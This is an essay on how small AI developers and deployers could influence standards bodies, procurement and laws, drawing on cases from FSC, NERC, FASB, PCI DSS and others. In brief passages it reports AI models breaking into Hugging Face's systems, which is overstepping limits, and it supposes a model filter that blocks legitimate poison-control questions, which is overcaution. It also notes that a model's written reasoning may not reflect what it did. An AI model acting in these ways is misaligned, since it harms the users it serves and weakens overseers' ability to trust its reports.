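| British energy codes | Companies that have signed, with help on request | Help with drafting and meetings | Possible, but often slow | One approved reform took until 2017 to apply fully |

The evidence gets thinner from left to right, partly because attendance is easy to count and partly because sponsors rarely ask for a record of which comments changed which clauses. A funder could require such a record, and it would take little work to write, since SBS described the window request, including the before and after, in two sentences.

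SBS got its best results by drafting text and getting involved early, neither of which required a vote. The critical friend helps a small company in a similar way, by improving a proposal before opponents see it. A hospital that wanted a clause on notice of model changes would probably benefit more from fifty days of a paid drafter's time than from a subsidised vote.

### Who the funded experts speak for

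Someone has to decide what "small companies" want. SBS describes itself as the voice of 25 million small and medium-sized enterprises, through 22 member associations. Its working groups cover fields as different as lifts, construction and protective equipment. Most of these companies will use AI built by others, while a few develop it.

Those two groups would disagree on many AI questions, just as hospitals and small developers would disagree over notice of model changes. SBS could speak for either group and truthfully say it was defending small companies.

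Its compatibility test may favour the developer. The version introduced in December 2025 gives more weight to compliance costs, which fall on the company that must follow the standard. A clause that protected small customers at the expense of small suppliers could score badly, even if it helped ten times as many companies as it burdened. An expert who follows four groups has little time to ask members which side they prefer.

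The legal test for SBS's mandate measures how many countries' associations support the organisation, so SBS could pass it with hardly any AI companies behind it. SBS partly makes up for this by drawing on the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents it at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. But the Alliance's members are technology companies, so its expertise reflects a producer's point of view.

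Funding small developers and small deployers separately would be more honest, though it would cost more and leave each group with fewer experts. It would be cheaper to have a funded expert publish a position before each important meeting and record which members disagreed. The British approach avoids the problem because the critical friend helps a company speak for itself, but it works only for companies that have enough time to call.

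Codex delegations can have a similar problem. If a trade ministry sends someone who cares mainly about exporters, that country's consumers will be represented in name only.

The European record gives little support to the other common objection, at least in its crude form, that funded groups will avoid offending whoever pays them. SBS, ANEC and BEUC all receive EU money. In 2025 SBS nonetheless urged the rejection of a draft Commission request on structural metal products because the deadlines were unrealistic and the burdens on small companies too heavy, and the Commission agreed to reissue it with new timelines. ANEC and BEUC have publicly told the Commission that its system fails consumers.

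A funder can quietly shape the work of the organisations it supports by choosing what to pay for. The 2026 call ties the grants to the Commission's work programmes, and the proposed regulation may tie them to the standards the Commission requests. ANEC wants the law to name the funded organisations, which would protect them from losing a grant after making a comment the funder disliked. It would also make them harder to replace if they stopped representing their constituents.

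The problem would be worse if frontier developers paid. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could easily afford to fund participation by small developers and hospitals, but a downstream firm that already depends on one of the three for its model would then also depend on them for its seat. A fixed levy on frontier developers, with an outside body choosing who receives the money, would reduce that risk. The outside body would also need to let recipients choose their own topics, because otherwise a hospital could be funded to discuss bioweapons tests instead of the issues that concern it.

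## Reserved seats, balanced voting and small-company councils

Small Business Standards won its changes without a vote, but the committees could have ignored it. Some standards bodies give weaker parties formal power instead. They limit each group's share of a committee, weight votes so that a small group counts as much as a large one, or reserve seats.

### The one-third limit

ANSI's one-third limit for safety standards applies to each interest category. Standards bodies must consider at least three categories (producer, user and general interest) and can add others, such as insurers or labour, according to ANSI (2025).

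In ANSI's example of consensus, a majority of members vote and at least two thirds of those voting, excluding abstentions, approve. Suppose a committee of 30 includes ten producers, the most the limit allows. If all ten vote against a clause and the other 20 vote for it, it gets exactly two thirds and passes. If one user misses the vote, support falls to 19 out of 29, or 65.5%, and the clause fails. In this case, the limit stops producers from blocking a clause only if every other member votes for it.

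Standards bodies typically classify members by the business interests of their employer or of whoever sponsors their participation. Members, including consultants, must disclose outside funding in case it changes their category. AARST (2026), an American association that writes standards on radon gas, discloses each voting member's name, affiliation, sponsors and category on request. CEN and CENELEC publish less about the people writing Europe's AI standards.

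A committee can still meet the test with little real balance, as the INCITS board could with its three producer categories. ANSI forbids creating categories to avoid the balance requirements, but a critic would have to show that the committee created them for that purpose. A committee that exceeds the limit must try to recruit members from the missing interests, but ANSI doesn't require it to succeed.

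Consultants and registrars make the count harder to interpret, because many of them earn their living from the companies that use the standards. In the ISO committee on environmental management that Morikawa and Morrison studied, a third of the participants at international meetings came from industry, which would meet ANSI's test. But almost 40% were consultants, registrars or staff of standards bodies, according to the Pacific Institute (2013).

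There is little direct evidence that the limit changes what standards require. The plastic conduit case is somewhat encouraging because the steel companies had to go outside the expert panel to win.

In a frontier AI body, the limit would hardly affect three dominant members. With one seat each on a committee of 30, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would hold only a tenth of the seats. The limit would restrict deployers more, because thousands of them would have to share at most ten seats.

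### Six groups for ISO 26000

ISO used more detailed categories when it wrote ISO 26000, its 2010 guidance on social responsibility. The six categories were consumers, government, industry, labour, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category for "service, support, research and others" (ISO, 2005). Each national standards body could nominate up to six experts, with no more than two from the same category, according to SOMO's *Developing the future ISO SR 26000 Standard* (2007).

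These categories separate interests that ANSI's basic three might combine, such as workers and consumers, but they put all of industry together. A ten-person software firm would share a category with Google and possibly with a private hospital. For a frontier standard, it would be more useful to separate producers from users, as ANSI does, and also large producers from small ones.

ISO gave each group two seats on the task force that revised the text, one for an expert from a developed country and one for an expert from a developing country (ISO, 2008). The working group had received some 5,200 comments on a single draft, so the people who sorted and answered them had a lot of influence.

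National delegations were less balanced. *Can ISO, in its current form, be an organization for societal standards?* lists them as they stood in November 2009, and some, such as Armenia's and Azerbaijan's, did not cover all six groups. National standards bodies also held the final vote, so neither labour nor consumers could block the text as a group.

ISO 26000 gives advice and sets no requirements for certification. Companies had less to lose from it than they would from a binding rule on testing AI models, so its success is weak evidence that the same categories would work for a frontier standard.

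### A veto for each chamber

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose label appears on wood and paper from forests that meet its standards, gives its interest groups more power. Members belong to an economic, environmental or social chamber. According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber has a third of the voting weight, split equally between members from the global North and South. Within each half, organisations hold 90% of the weight and individuals hold 10%.

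This helps groups with few members. If the southern half of the social chamber contained five organisations, each would have 3% of FSC's total voting weight, compared with 0.15% each if the northern half of the economic chamber contained 100.

A motion needs two thirds of the votes overall and a majority in every chamber, according to FSC. Each chamber therefore has a veto. At the 2022 assembly, a motion on mandatory traceability, meant to stop traders passing off other wood as certified, won 74% overall. It failed because the economic chamber voted against it by 54% to 46%, according to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*. Members with about 18% of the total voting weight blocked it. Another motion, which would have required companies that advertise an FSC certificate to handle some certified wood, won 69% and failed in the same way.

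Earthsight, which campaigns against illegal logging, supported both motions, but its figures show that the veto can also block measures industry supports. It reports that 73% of the economic chamber backed a measure to let FSC expel members for denigrating it, but the environmental and social chambers rejected the measure. All three chambers agreed by large majorities to accept some plantations on land cleared of natural forest between 1994 and 2020, which FSC had previously excluded.

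The votes are good evidence that a weaker group can stop a rule it dislikes, but they don't show whether the forests are better managed.

If frontier developers had their own chamber with three members, any two of them could veto any proposal. Deployers could also veto proposals, so they could block a clause letting developers change models without notice, but they could not force developers to accept a clause requiring notice. If neither clause passed, the developers' own policies and contracts would still apply.

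### Ten segments without a veto

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes standards to prevent blackouts, and they become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. NERC divides voters into ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, and large and small customers. Its *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) gives the segments equal weight and aims to prevent any single interest category from defeating a proposal.

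NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment, leaving out abstentions and any no votes that come without comments. It then averages these shares, and a standard passes only if the average is at least two thirds. A segment with fewer than ten voters counts as a tenth of a full segment per voter. At least 75% of the people who signed up for the ballot must also respond.

NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024) includes an invented ballot with 346 votes in favour and 116 against. That is 75% support by headcount, but the weighted result is only 68.6%, because the 240 transmission owners who voted count no more as a group than the ten brokers. The standard would fail if two brokers switched from yes to no, while it would take 38 transmission owners switching to have the same effect.

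Giving segments equal weight has not brought customers into the process. According to NERC's *MSPPTF White Paper* (2025), the pool of registered voters shrank by 15% between 2017 and 2024, and the customer segments are chronically short of members. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight. A large segment still can't overwhelm a small one, but a segment with three voters has less than a third of the voting power NERC's rules reserve for it.

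### One clause under four voting rules

Suppose a frontier AI body has three frontier developers, 20 small developers and 1,000 deployers as members. They vote on a clause requiring developers to give 30 days' notice before changing a model. All three frontier developers vote no. In the first two cases below, 900 deployers vote yes and 100 vote no. The rules modelled on FSC leave out FSC's division into northern and southern halves and its separate weights for individuals.

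| Rule | 14 of 20 small developers vote yes | 12 of 20 small developers vote yes | All small developers and deployers vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote; two thirds needed | 89.3%, passes | 89.1%, passes | 99.7%, passes |
| Three groups of equal weight; two thirds needed | 53.3%, fails | 50%, fails | 66.7%, passes |
| FSC's rule: as above, plus a majority in each group | Fails | Fails | Fails |
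| NERC's rule: groups under ten voters count for less | 69.6%, passes | 65.2%, fails | 87%, passes |

Under NERC's rule, the frontier developers' group counts for 0.3 and each of the other groups counts for 1. With 14 small developers in favour, the clause gets 0.7 from them and 0.9 from the deployers, for a total of 1.6 out of a possible 2.3, or 69.6%.

The three frontier developers cannot block the clause alone under this rule, but they need only a few allies. If two small developers change sides, the clause fails, even though 912 of the 1,023 members still support it. Under FSC's rule, the frontier developers can block it alone.

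Under a one-member, one-vote rule, deployers could outvote frontier developers on every issue, including how to secure model weights. Frontier developers would have little reason to join a voluntary body where they would always lose.

NERC's rule fits this membership best, but the result depends on how many groups there are, so whoever draws up the groups decides many of the later votes. If deployers were split into hospitals, banks and other businesses, each with full voting weight, they would have three of the 4.3 units.

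### FINRA's small-firm seats

FINRA's by-laws reserve board seats for brokerage firms by size. Firms with up to 150 registered staff elect three governors, as do firms with 500 or more, and those in between elect one. Small firms are roughly nine tenths of the membership but elect only about an eighth of the board. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it.

These seats replaced a voting system that gave small firms more power. FINRA began in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers took over regulatory work from the New York Stock Exchange. Before then, every firm in the association had one vote in elections for governors, so small firms could win if they organised. The members voted for the new arrangement, which came with a $35,000 payment to each firm. Small firms now have three guaranteed seats but no vote on the large firms' seats.

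It is hard to tell what the seats have achieved, because FINRA does not publish how each governor votes. One possible achievement is a shorter rulebook for firms that only advise on mergers and help companies raise capital, which FINRA proposed in 2014 and which took effect in 2017. The small-firm governors may have helped, but merger advisers had also been lobbying regulators for lighter treatment.

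If the planned Standards Authority copied these seats, three governors elected by deployers would learn of proposals early, while the scope could still change. They would need allies to win a vote, and at FINRA those would come mainly from the governors outside the industry. If the Authority copied the small-firm seats but not the seats for outside governors, the deployers' governors would usually lose.

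### The Private Company Council

American accounting instead has a separate council that proposes changes for smaller players. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) sets the rules for company accounts in the United States. Private companies had complained for years that FASB wrote the rules for listed companies, whose investors need more detail than a private company's local bank does.

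In January 2011 a panel of accountants, lenders and business owners recommended a separate board for private companies. The foundation that oversees FASB proposed a weaker council instead, with a FASB member in the chair. It received more than 7,000 letters, many from supporters of a separate board. In May 2012 the foundation created the council, called the Private Company Council, but gave it an independent chair.

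The council cannot change a rule by itself. Two thirds of its members must support a proposal, and then a majority of FASB must endorse it before it goes out for public comment. After reading the comments, the council votes again, and FASB must endorse the final version.

Goodwill was one of its first subjects. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company above the value of that company's identifiable assets minus its debts. Since 2001 American companies had kept goodwill on their books indefinitely and tested it at least once a year for a loss of value. The test could require an outside appraiser, and many lenders to private companies ignored goodwill anyway.

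If a private company pays $5 million for a rival whose identifiable assets are worth $3 million after debts, it records the $2 million difference as goodwill. Under the council's proposal, it could amortise (write off) the goodwill at $200,000 a year for ten years, and test it for a loss in value only after an event that suggested one, such as the departure of a major customer.

The council first met in December 2012 and took up goodwill early the next year. FASB endorsed a draft in June 2013 and published it in July. The draft tied the write-off period to the useful life of the main asset acquired, up to ten years. After receiving comments, the council and FASB simplified this to ten years, or less if the company could justify it. FASB endorsed the final version in November and issued it in January 2014 as an option for private companies.

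The change lasted, and in 2019 FASB extended the option to non-profit organisations. FASB also considered bringing back amortisation for listed companies but dropped that project in 2022, so private companies got an option that much larger companies did not.

This is the best evidence of influence from any of these designs, because one request can be traced into a final text. The council may not deserve all the credit, since FASB had already made the annual test easier in 2011 and might have gone further under the same pressure without the council. It is also difficult to know how many private companies use the option, because they rarely publish their accounts.

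A similar council for small AI developers could propose cheaper tests or simpler reports, and the main body would have to consider them. But unlike a private company's bank, which can ask for extra figures if it dislikes the simpler accounts, a patient cannot ask a software firm to run a safety test that the firm's exemption let it skip. Deployers, as well as the main body, would therefore need to agree to any exemption.

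A council of deployers would have a harder job, because it would mostly ask for new duties on other companies. FASB could grant the goodwill request with little effect on anyone else. A requirement of 30 days' notice would burden the three most powerful members of a frontier body, and they might refuse to endorse it. The council would at least put the request on record and force a decision, whereas no one had to give a decision to the small firms that commented on the EU code of practice.

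### When no proposal can pass

Giving more groups formal power creates more chances of deadlock. In November 2025 a proposed NERC standard on collecting detailed computer models of equipment connected to the grid got only 32% support, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2025). NERC normally revises a failed draft and holds another ballot, sometimes several times.

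Low turnout can also defeat a standard that has strong support. In another of NERC's invented ballots, a standard wins 83% of the weighted vote but fails because only 64% of the pool responds. If all 1,023 members of the imaginary AI body had signed up for the ballot, the notice clause would fail if 256 of them did not respond. A body with thousands of deployers would do better to set a separate quorum for each group, as FSC does, or let deployers elect representatives.

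NERC can break a deadlock because a regulator sets deadlines. In August 2024 its board used a special power for the first time, after voters had repeatedly rejected a standard on keeping solar, wind and battery plants running during disturbances. NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time* explains that the failed ballots had put a FERC deadline at risk. The board later used the same power for a cold-weather standard. According to NERC, it ordered a new draft and a 45-day public comment period, then planned to review the result itself.

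FSC has no regulator to force a decision, so a blocked proposal must wait until every chamber will accept some version of it. Three years after the traceability motion failed, members approved a "roadmap" for a digital system to check claims about certified wood, according to FSC (2025). The roadmap is progress on a similar problem, but it is easier for members to accept than a requirement.

Deadlock in a frontier AI body would hurt deployers more than frontier developers. If a notice clause failed to pass, the developers could carry on under their own policies, while banks and hospitals would continue to get whatever notice their contracts provided. A deadline would help only if missing it led to something the developers disliked, such as a government agency writing the clause itself. The planned Standards Authority has no government overseer that could do this.

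### Who belongs in which group

Whether a company counts as a user depends on what the standards cover. In February 2026 NERC's board appointed a Google employee to a technical committee seat for large electricity customers, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). The seat for small customers went to someone from New Jersey's Division of Rate Counsel, a public office that represents utility customers. Google is an electricity customer, but its employee's appointment shows that a seat for users can go to a powerful company.

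Large companies may also qualify for several groups at once. NERC allows a company and its affiliates one vote in each segment they qualify for, and some commenters told NERC that large utilities can dominate this way. Microsoft trains AI models, builds products on OpenAI's models and uses AI in its own offices. Under a similar rule, Microsoft could vote as a developer, a downstream developer and a deployer.

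A few extra votes could change the outcome in a small group. Suppose each of the three frontier developers in the worked example had an affiliate that counted as a small developer, and all three affiliates voted no. Support among small developers would drop from 14 of 20 to 14 of 23. The weighted result under NERC's rule would drop from 69.6% to 65.6%, and the notice clause would fail.

FSC's chambers also contain mixed interests. In Australia, the economic chamber has included certification bodies, consultants and consumer associations alongside timber companies, according to Timberbiz. FSC's board decides which chamber an individual or research institution should join, according to FSC US's *Membership Chambers*. In 2025 members approved a motion on criteria for these assignments. Another motion in FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) proposed a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples, but FSC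 did not list it among those that passed. Four equal chambers would have reduced each existing chamber's share of the vote from a third to a quarter.

Even honest disclosure of conflicts of interest can leave too few people to make a decision. FSC's complaints panel had one member from each chamber. Kim Carstensen, then FSC's director general, called this a weakness because it was hard to find people with enough experience who were not "implicated in the case", according to Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*. The problem grew with the size of the company under investigation. A frontier AI body could face the same difficulty because few people can test the models.

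NERC is trying to solve its problem of multiple votes. Its 2025 white paper suggested replacing the open pool with two representatives from each of 11 sectors and making each corporate family choose a single sector. *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NERC's board accepted final recommendations in February 2026 and that NERC collected comments on the necessary rule changes until 17 June. *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* (Curry) puts the new body at around 24 members and reports concern that it will lack the open pool's broad input.

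The 2025 version would have put large and small electricity customers in one sector, where Google and an advocate for New Jersey households could have competed for the same two seats. The American Public Power Association's *MRC Policy Input to NERC Board* (2025) points out that existing voters must approve changes to NERC's process manual, which gives them some control over their replacement.

### Votes without expertise

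NERC's white paper reports that some people vote no because they have not read the proposed standard. Their caution may be reasonable, since a bad standard could expose their company to penalties, but their votes could also defeat a standard that would prevent blackouts. Uninformed voters could do similar damage in a frontier AI body, where a clinic might receive a long draft about protecting model weights.

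NERC already discourages careless opposition by ignoring no votes that come without comments. Under its 2025 plan, each representative would also have to consult their sector and publish a written reason for every vote. This would help a clinic, which could leave the reading to its representative and check afterwards how they had voted. A representative who always agreed with a frontier developer would also be easier to notice.

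The Private Company Council avoids much of the problem by having a small group of members who prepare, audit or use private companies' accounts. FASB's staff help them with the technical work. A deployers' council would need similar staff, because its members would know what goes wrong after a model update but might not know how to write a testable clause about it.

A frontier body could also give different groups power over different parts of a standard. Deployers might have a full share of the votes on clauses such as those requiring notice of changes, but only a right to comment on tests for biological weapons. Some clauses would be hard to classify. A rule on urgent security fixes, for example, concerns both the safety of the model and how much warning a hospital gets before its software changes.

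## Influence from outside the committee

A bank that cannot persuade a committee to adopt a notice clause can ask for one in its contract. It can also join other customers in asking, or support a competing standard. Small companies can ask legislators to exempt them from a law entirely.

### What the largest customer could change

The US federal government is about as powerful as a buyer of AI can be. In August 2025 its central purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), added OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to its list of approved vendors. The three companies joined a platform whose contract terms were already set, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA then drafted an AI-specific clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026.

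People outside the agency influenced the clause. At a listening session in July, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, proposed three questions for deciding which government data to protect. They were whether the data is tied to government use, whether it reveals how the government operates, and whether someone could infer this even if no single record reveals it. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that the final definition uses nearly the same questions. No small software firm can show a similar match between its request and a specific passage in the EU code of practice. However, GSA may already have been considering a similar test.

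Companies that sell other developers' models had a harder problem. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) describes more than 75 comments on the revised draft. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, objected to answering for models it does not control, and wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia worried instead that the duties would pass down to publishers of open models who never handle government data. Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026) reports that GSA issued the rule anyway, with some changes industry groups had requested. Contractors must still supply certain documentation and testing methods on request, so a small contractor depends on what its model supplier will tell it.

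Even the Pentagon could not get every supplier to accept its terms. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI instead, according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026). Ramos's *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI* recounts that the Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and that Anthropic sued. The Pentagon wanted looser limits, so giving buyers more influence would not necessarily make models safer.

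A rural hospital can also change suppliers, but losing its business might have little effect on the supplier. Roberts and Ziosi warn that even large customers may struggle to push AI developers into certification because they are spread across so many sectors.

Customers also lose influence when they buy through another company. Suppose 900 public agencies each spend $1 million a year on AI products, and the sellers pass a tenth of the money to one frontier developer. The developer receives $90 million, which is less than 0.2% of revenue for the $50 billion company in the earlier example. But just one of those contracts would provide half the revenue of a software firm that takes in $2 million a year. The agencies can therefore expect much more attention from the software firm than from the developer of the model inside its product.

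### The GovAI Coalition

American cities have tried to combine their buying power. In 2023, vendors were reluctant to answer questions from San José staff about privacy and data use, according to GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. Other agencies had the same trouble. About 50 of them met that November, and the GovAI Coalition now has over 900 member agencies in seven countries, according to GovEvents' *GovAI Coalition Summit 2026*.

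The GovAI Coalition's best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a list of 23 open-ended questions for vendors about topics such as training data and performance. The coalition also offers a template vendor agreement and a hub of shared contracts. Pavilion's *AI Contract Hub from GovAI Coalition* advertises the hub as a way to strengthen collective bargaining, but Pavilion helps run it.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Disclosure or Marketing?* that hundreds of vendors use the FactSheet. They examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Sixteen of the FactSheets earned the top score for explaining what the product was for, but 22 earned the lowest score for describing training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Vendors gave no performance results in 21 of the 39.

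Some vendors were protecting trade secrets, because competitors can obtain documents from public agencies through freedom of information requests. Others told the researchers they could not answer because they had built on GPT-4 or another company's model and could not see what data had gone into it. Several suggested adding standard options for the common models, since "everyone is using GPT". This would save time, but a city would learn nothing new unless the frontier developer supplied more information.

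There appears to be no public record of a frontier developer changing its terms or documentation because of the coalition. Kuehnert and colleagues report no such change, but they were studying the FactSheets and did not set out to track developers' contracts. The available evidence suggests that the coalition has changed what small vendors write about their products but has had no visible effect further up the supply chain.

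The agencies have not used all their power. The GovAI Coalition's slides from the end of 2023 described a FactSheet that "directs industry", but left formal adoption by each agency optional. A vendor that gives a vague answer can still win the contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends making fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract. In the state AI contracts it analyzed from California, Florida and Utah, 77% of provisions were boilerplate and 5.3% dealt with transparency.

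It also warns that shared contracts can lock many governments into the same terms. If the first city negotiates badly, the cities that copy its contract get a bad deal too. If they all require documents that their vendors cannot obtain, they may get fewer bidders and no more information.

### The banks' shared controls

Banks are richer than cities and have regulators who expect them to control their suppliers. In June 2025 the Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), a non-profit whose members include large banks, launched a project to write common controls for AI services. FINOS (2025) listed Citi, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, BMO and RBC among the participants, along with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, but did not name OpenAI or Anthropic. According to BizTech (2025), the controls were still to come that November.

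A related FINOS project, the AI Governance Framework, is further along. It pairs risks with measures against them, and many of the measures need no help from the company that trained the model. For example, the bank whose agent handles disputed payments can restrict which systems the agent may use, require a person to approve large refunds, and record every action the agent takes. These controls would limit the damage from a bad model update, but the bank would still not know the update was coming.

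FINOS has also tried to change guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The board consulted on good practice for banks that use AI. In its reply, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, FINOS asked the board to replace "chain-of-thought logging" (keeping the reasoning that a model writes out) with a record of decisions and actions. It argued that the written reasoning may not reflect what the model did. The request is specific enough to check against the board's final report.

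Large banks pay for much of this work, and their controls may suit a company with a big compliance department better than a credit union. But the framework is open source, so the credit union can use it without helping to fund it. This is one of the few cases in this field where Olson's free-rider problem helps the smaller party.

As with the cities, there is no public sign that a frontier developer has changed its contract terms or model documentation because of the FINOS controls. The cloud companies' participation might lead to changes in the services through which banks use the models. That would be useful, but it would not give banks a say in how the models are trained or tested.

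### SAFE and AIUC-1

Companies that dislike a standard, or don't want to wait for one, can write their own. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, the alliance proposed guidelines called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Linux Foundation published the guidelines for comment.

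Under SAFE, an organisation could confidentially report a security incident, an agent's misbehaviour or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the reports, warn those affected and identify recurring failures. If five banks reported that their agents had begun refusing the same kind of refund in the same week, each would learn that the fault was probably not its own. At present only the frontier developer can see that pattern. The banks would still need the developer to tell them what had changed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance.

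The alliance's members contribute software and staff time, and it has no known cash budget. Its members include deployers such as Visa, Capital One and BlackRock, but joining the alliance is not the same as adopting SAFE, which was still a draft in August. The alliance also includes powerful companies. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to companies that run open models, so it benefits if customers and governments see those models as safe. A small developer may find Nvidia helpful on open weights but indifferent to the cost of compliance.

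AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, relies on insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco start-up, wrote it with advice from outside security specialists. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and a fund run by Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub.

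A company that sells an agent can earn a certificate by having an auditor check its controls and having the agent tested against attacks and errors. The agent is retested during the year. Passing helps the company buy insurance against losses the agent causes. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the automation company UiPath both have the certificate. They are downstream or specialised developers with large customers to reassure, and a certificate may shorten their sales negotiations.

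Insurance gives the start-up that wrote the standard a reason to be strict that the credit rating agencies lacked, because an insurer loses money when a certified agent fails. But the start-up also earns more when more companies pass, and its incentive to be strict weakens if another insurer carries most of the risk. There is no public record of claims yet to show whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

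AIUC-1 applies to the finished agent, so it covers the risks of use that frontier frameworks tend to leave out. It also puts the work on the company that sells the agent, which has to retest if the underlying model changes without notice and may then have to explain a failure to its insurer. Insurers could eventually charge less for agents built on models whose developers give notice of changes, which would give those developers a commercial reason to do so, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

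### What merchants won from the card companies

Shops that accept payment cards have been subject for two decades to security rules that other companies wrote. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB published a common standard, PCI DSS, in December 2004, and set up a council to maintain it in 2006. Merchants can pay to join the council as participating organisations, which lets them comment on drafts and stand for its board of advisers. The card companies still control the council, and they enforce the standard through contracts with the banks that process merchants' payments. A shop that refuses to comply risks fines and, eventually, losing the ability to take cards.

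Besides objecting to the cost, the National Retail Federation, the main American retail trade association, wrote to the council in October 2007 that card-company rules made merchants keep customers' card numbers for up to 18 months in case of disputes. Merchants had to spend heavily to protect numbers they did not want. The federation proposed letting them keep only an authorisation code and a receipt with a shortened number. Merchants had the kind of knowledge that deployers have, because they could see that one rule was creating the danger that another required them to guard against.

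Merchants repeated the complaint to a congressional subcommittee in March 2009. In July 2010 Visa announced that its rules did not require merchants to store full card numbers, and that banks had to accept shortened ones in disputes. Visa called this a clarification of existing rules, but it was a real change for merchants whose banks had been demanding full numbers.

Visa's announcement closely matched the federation's letter but came almost three years later. In between, the payment processor Heartland disclosed a breach that exposed about 130 million card numbers, which gave Visa its own reason to want fewer numbers stored. The merchants probably helped by offering a fix that also served the card companies.

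They had less success when they challenged the card companies' control of the council. In 2016 the federation asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the council, arguing that competitors should not jointly write rules for their own customers, but the card companies still run it. Some legislators had already strengthened the companies' position. Since 2010, a Nevada law has required businesses that accept cards to comply with PCI DSS, although no legislature wrote the standard.

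Small merchants later won a narrower concession. In January 2025 the council removed two new requirements about scripts on payment pages, due to take effect at the end of March, from the short questionnaire used by many online shops that outsource their payments. Shops instead had to confirm that their sites were not susceptible to script attacks, but checking this properly might take nearly as much work as meeting the original requirements.

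Frontier developers would have less reason than Visa to settle an argument of this kind. Stolen card numbers cost banks and card companies money, while much of the harm from an unannounced model update falls on the customer. Downstream developers would do best to request changes that also save frontier developers trouble, such as a standard format for reporting faults.

### Laws that spare smaller companies

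Legislators can help small developers by exempting them. The main thresholds depend on computing power and revenue:

| Rule | Who has the full duties | What others are spared |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Writing and publishing a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, also with revenue above $500 million | Similar duties, including a published framework |
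| EU guidelines on modified models | Companies whose modification uses more than a third of the original training computation | The duties of a model provider |

SB 53 still requires smaller frontier developers, those above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold, to publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

The choice of measure matters as much as the threshold. New York's legislature first passed a bill covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. The amended law uses revenue instead. A start-up that had raised $1 billion and sold almost nothing could have been fully covered by the first version but avoids the heaviest duties under the second, even though its model could be just as dangerous as one from a company with many customers.

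Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the EU threshold. Training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the threshold for modifying it would be a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24. A firm that fine-tuned it on 100 million tokens would use about 4.2 × 10^19, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. A firm that exceeded the threshold would have duties only for its modification and would not have to document the whole original model.

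These exemptions are worth having, because a ten-person firm does not need to hire someone to write a framework about biological weapons for a product that summarises invoices. But small firms still buy models from developers that have written such frameworks. Suppose a developer tightens a filter to meet its own policy, and the filter starts blocking legitimate questions from a poison-control centre that uses a small firm's software. SB 53 requires the developer to publish and follow its framework, but not to consult the software firm or warn it about the filter.

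An exemption may leave small companies with less influence, because it removes their most pressing reason to follow the debate. Once a law exempts them, their trade associations are likely to work on other issues. Legislators then hear mainly from campaigners and the companies that the law covers, neither of which has to retest a product after each model update.

An exemption from one law does not carry over to another. Under the EU's AI Act, a hospital that used a general-purpose assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first could become the legal provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power it had used. In the United States, a small contractor not covered by SB 53 could still have to give the federal government documents under GSA's clause.

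California has left some decisions open. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists choices that will shape how the law works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar legal frameworks, so California's decisions may spread.

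SB 53 gives outsiders a formal way to influence its definitions. It requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to them each year and to consider input from industry, academics and the open-source community. A small developer could use that review to argue that the law should continue not to cover it. But a hospital that wanted 30 days' notice of model changes would have to ask the legislature to require it, or go back to its supplier.
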